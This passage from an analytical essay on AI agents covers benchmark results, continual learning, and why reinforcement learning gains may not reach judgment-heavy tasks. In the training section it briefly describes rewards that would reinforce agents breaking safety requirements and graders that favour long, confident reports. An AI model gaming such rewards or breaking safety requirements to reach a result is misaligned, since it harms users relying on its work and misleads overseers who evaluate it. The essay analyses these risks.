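of them, and a good result on Monday tells the owner little about Tuesday. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes.

Some failures look systematic. Agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5 percent of cases. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3 percent of the time. When preparing records for a laptop handover, they failed to spot and hide a confidential bank token in 18.6 percent of attempts. Overall, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 percent of attempts, and in about 10 percent of those that got broadly the right result.

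The scaffold also affected scores. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. The choice of model generally had a larger effect, but the scaffold made more difference with more capable models. ShellBench did not test the scaffolds inside several consumer products, so people who use those products may see better or worse results.

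The reported scores have no human baseline. People also forget school pickups, but presumably less often than four times out of five. A fair comparison would give human assistants the same cluttered inboxes and time limit, and would also test them three times.

### Clocks and household robots

In September 2025, Alek Safar published ClockBench, which uses 180 pictures of analog clocks. People read 89.1 percent of them correctly, while the best model read 13.3 percent correctly. When a model read the time correctly, it could usually also add hours or change time zones, so the main difficulty was seeing where the hands were.

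Reading an analog clock requires combining the angles of two hands. At 2:55, the hour hand is only 2.5 degrees short of the three, so a reader who takes the nearest number will answer 3:55. Children learn to avoid this mistake by using the minute hand to work out the hour. When Stanford's AI Index for 2026 came out in April, the best model scored 50.1 percent on reading clocks, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Models had closed about half of the gap in well under a year. GPT-6 Astra came out months later, so today's best score may be considerably higher.

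The index also reported that robots succeed at only about 12 percent of household tasks, most of which an ordinary adult does easily. Household work is mostly physical, but it also takes a lot of thinking, such as working out where a lid has gone or what to do after dropping it.

In an announcement quoted by thezvi, Anthropic claims that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it to do. A company video shows robots under the model's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a public benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models that ran with the same scaffold and most of the AI systems built specifically for robots.

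A video doesn't show how many attempts failed, and a simulated arm's gripper never wears out. The RoboDojo and household figures also come from different tests, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. Still, the result would be surprising if training on text, code and mathematics helped only in those areas.

### Learning on the job

A new employee who spends a month at a company learns who approves purchases, which customers pay late and which parts of the software break. Such knowledge can save a lot of time. In METR's original time-horizon study, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to resolve some of METR's own software issues. The contractors were skilled programmers, so most of the difference presumably came from unfamiliarity with the code.

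An agent with frozen weights starts every job as the contractor did, unless its scaffold supplies notes from earlier jobs. Continual learning, which means learning new things after deployment without losing old ones, would let it become more like the maintainer. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that notes are a poor substitute. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched the instrument. Each student gets one try, and after a mistake the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, but Patel argues that no set of instructions would be good enough.

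Patel's comparison is persuasive for skills that depend on practice, but much of what an office worker learns in the first month is easier to write down than how to play the saxophone. "Send invoices over $5,000 to Maria" works as a note. It is harder to write down how to tell when a client's polite email means trouble, which an experienced employee can recognize but may be unable to explain.

*LifelongAgentBench* (2025) tested the note-taking approach directly by giving agents a series of related tasks involving databases, operating systems and collections of linked facts, and letting them reread records of their earlier attempts. The records helped only somewhat, because many were irrelevant to the current task and they took up space in the model's input. The models tested are now old, and newer ones can process far more text, which eases the lack of space more than the problem of irrelevant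 records.

Other tests run for a long simulated period but measure endurance more than learning. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs, an agent manages a vending machine, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, while the one person who tried the same task ended with $844. Some of the model's runs went badly wrong, however. An agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that its stock was missing and never get the business going again, whereas a person would probably have checked the machine.

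An employer would want to know whether the agent is better in its eighth week than in its first, and neither test measures this. The employer could give the same new assignments to two copies of the model, one with everything it had recorded over eight weeks and one with nothing. The difference between them could then be compared with the improvement of a person hired on the day the agent started. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model with good records of its own reasoning can learn an unfamiliar game within a session. But the rules of those games don't change, and the whole history is short enough to condense. After eight weeks in an office, some of the agent's notes would be out of date, and it would have to know which ones.

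### Why training may not reach these tasks

Gains may not carry over to tasks that rely heavily on judgment, mainly because reinforcement learning depends on quick, correct scores, which those tasks seldom provide.

An unreliable score does less harm than one might expect if its mistakes are random. Suppose a grader misjudges any piece of work with probability $e$. Good work then earns a reward of 1 with probability $1-e$, and bad work does so with probability $e$, so the average difference between them is

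$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

With a mistake rate of 1 percent, the difference is 0.98. With a rate of 40 percent, it is 0.2, about a fifth as large. Training can still detect a difference that small, but it needs roughly 24 times as many attempts if about half of the work is good, because random noise averages out slowly. The extra attempts are a serious burden for tasks that take an agent a day, but they don't make training impossible.

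Consistent mistakes are worse because more data won't remove them. If graders tend to prefer long, confident reports, training will produce them. A reward that seems correct can also go wrong. In ShellBench, about a tenth of the attempts that got the right result also broke a safety requirement, so a reward based only on the result would reinforce those attempts along with the careful ones.

When a task takes a long time to score, developers can fit in fewer rounds of training. A developer can run thousands of coding problems overnight, update the weights and repeat the next day. If it takes a year to find out whether a research direction works, a developer could try a hundred directions in parallel, but would still have to wait a year before training on the first results.

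People face the same slow feedback and still acquire judgment, by learning from teachers who correct them along the way and from the record of other people's successes and failures. Language models have read a large part of that record. Developers can also have experts write detailed grading criteria and use another model to apply them. This makes part of a judgment-heavy task verifiable, but it works only for qualities the experts thought to list. Graders can check for the details that strong models miss on AA-Briefcase once someone has written them down, but it is much harder to list in advance what makes a new evaluation worth running.

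### Evidence that gains stay narrow

Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had specifically targeted. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

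WeirdML involves little of the judgment that METR was testing, since a program scores it by the accuracy of the model's predictions. If training gains failed to carry over fully even to a checkable programming task under unfamiliar conditions, there is more reason to doubt that they will carry over to choosing research directions. But the evidence is weak, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect.

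Data from inside AI companies give a more direct comparison because they show how agents do on the jobs employees assign. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark success or failure. Faisal reports his estimate that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and real research tasks has roughly tripled since June. But agents are improving at the real tasks too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts their success rate on four- to eight-hour jobs at 35 percent in October, up from 13 percent in March.

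Both sets of numbers are consistent with agents improving at messy work as they improve at benchmarks, but more slowly. If so, benchmark scores overstate both agents' present abilities and their speed of progress, though rising scores still indicate real improvement. It is uncertain how much of the gains carry over, partly because employees choose which tasks to delegate.

### Earlier limits that disappeared

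The main reply to these doubts draws on the history of AI. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that until roughly a decade earlier, it was easy to name basic things people could do and machines couldn't, such as recognizing an object in a photo, transcribing speech or working out what an ambiguous sentence meant. AI systems later matched people on long-standing tests of all three. Researchers then turned to tests that challenged experts, and AI systems passed many of those much sooner than expected. Karnofsky doubts that flawed tests fully explain this progress, because useful applications were growing at the same time.

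Progress has not slowed since. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 percent during 2025. A claim made in summer 2025 that FrontierMath's hardest problems were out of reach would have been wrong by the following September.

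This record is weaker evidence than it appears, because it consists mostly of benchmarks, and a task can become a benchmark only if someone can score it. Failures on tasks that are too hard to score therefore never count against the trend. Bengio and colleagues describe the gains they list as coming in fields where answers are easy to verify. We would expect many successes on such tasks whether or not the gains carry over to tasks that require judgment.

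METR's ratings are better evidence for the reply, because they concern judgment directly. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, even though evaluation design has no automatic score. Machines have also overtaken experts at persuasion, which few people would have called a verifiable task, though researchers can measure it by asking people what they believe before and after. The robot results for Fable 5.2 also support the reply, if they hold up outside Anthropic.

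The evidence favors partial carry-over. Judgment is improving, but two ratings a year apart aren't enough to tell how fast, and researchers who have seen a year of better models may unconsciously raise or lower their standards. METR could test for this by mixing the old designs with new ones from models and people, then asking researchers to score them all without knowing who made each one. It would be reasonable to accept the third premise if scores on such a test rose steadily over several generations of models. The doubters would have the better case if those scores stayed flat while scores on mathematics and code kept climbing.

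### What self-rewriting and sharing could fix

Self-rewriting has the same problem with judgment as reinforcement learning, because it requires a way to tell which changes are improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each new agent on at least ten tasks over 80 rounds. If each task were to design an evaluation, METR's researchers would have to read at least 800 designs. At half an hour each, that would take one person ten working weeks, and the machine would need each round's scores before starting the next. DGM-H did improve at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, but the conferences had already made those decisions, so its predictions could be checked against them.

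The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic doesn't remove this difficulty, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If AI mainly speeds up progress on those tasks, it could widen the gap between a model's coding ability and its judgment. It could also help indirectly, if researchers who spend less time on code have more time to grade work on less well-specified tasks.

Sharing does little to improve judgment when the copies have the same weights, because they tend to make the same mistakes about what is worth doing. It can help more with long office projects, where fresh agents could each read part of a huge file collection. But the stronger models' failures on AA-Briefcase come from details spread across several sources. If one agent reads the email about a new price and another reads the old spreadsheet, neither has any reason to report a conflict.

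Reliability looks easier to improve, because ShellBench's results differ widely between scaffolds, and an agent can edit and test a scaffold in days. One instruction, such as to check the family calendar before accepting any appointment, might fix a failure as regular as the missed school pickup. A developer could send that instruction to every agent the same afternoon. Random slips are harder to fix. An agent could rerun important jobs and compare the results, but some jobs, like paying a bill, are dangerous to repeat.

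AI systems can learn to read clocks without rewriting their own code or sharing what they learn. A program can draw any number of clock faces, each with a known correct time, so a developer can fix the weakness by training a model on them and checking its answers. An agent could even write the drawing program and propose the training run. Robots benefit from pooled data, as tests of RT-2-X showed, but they can gather physical experience only in real time, unless simulations are good enough to replace it.

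The two powers seem best suited to fixing AI systems' weakness at learning on the job, since such learning means changing through experience and keeping the result. Updating the weights risks the forgetting that SEAL showed after several lessons. Notes avoid that, and agents can share them with other agents at once, but a mistaken note spreads just as fast. For example, an agent that loses a client over price after sending a short email may record that clients dislike short emails, and every copy in the company could start writing long ones that same day.
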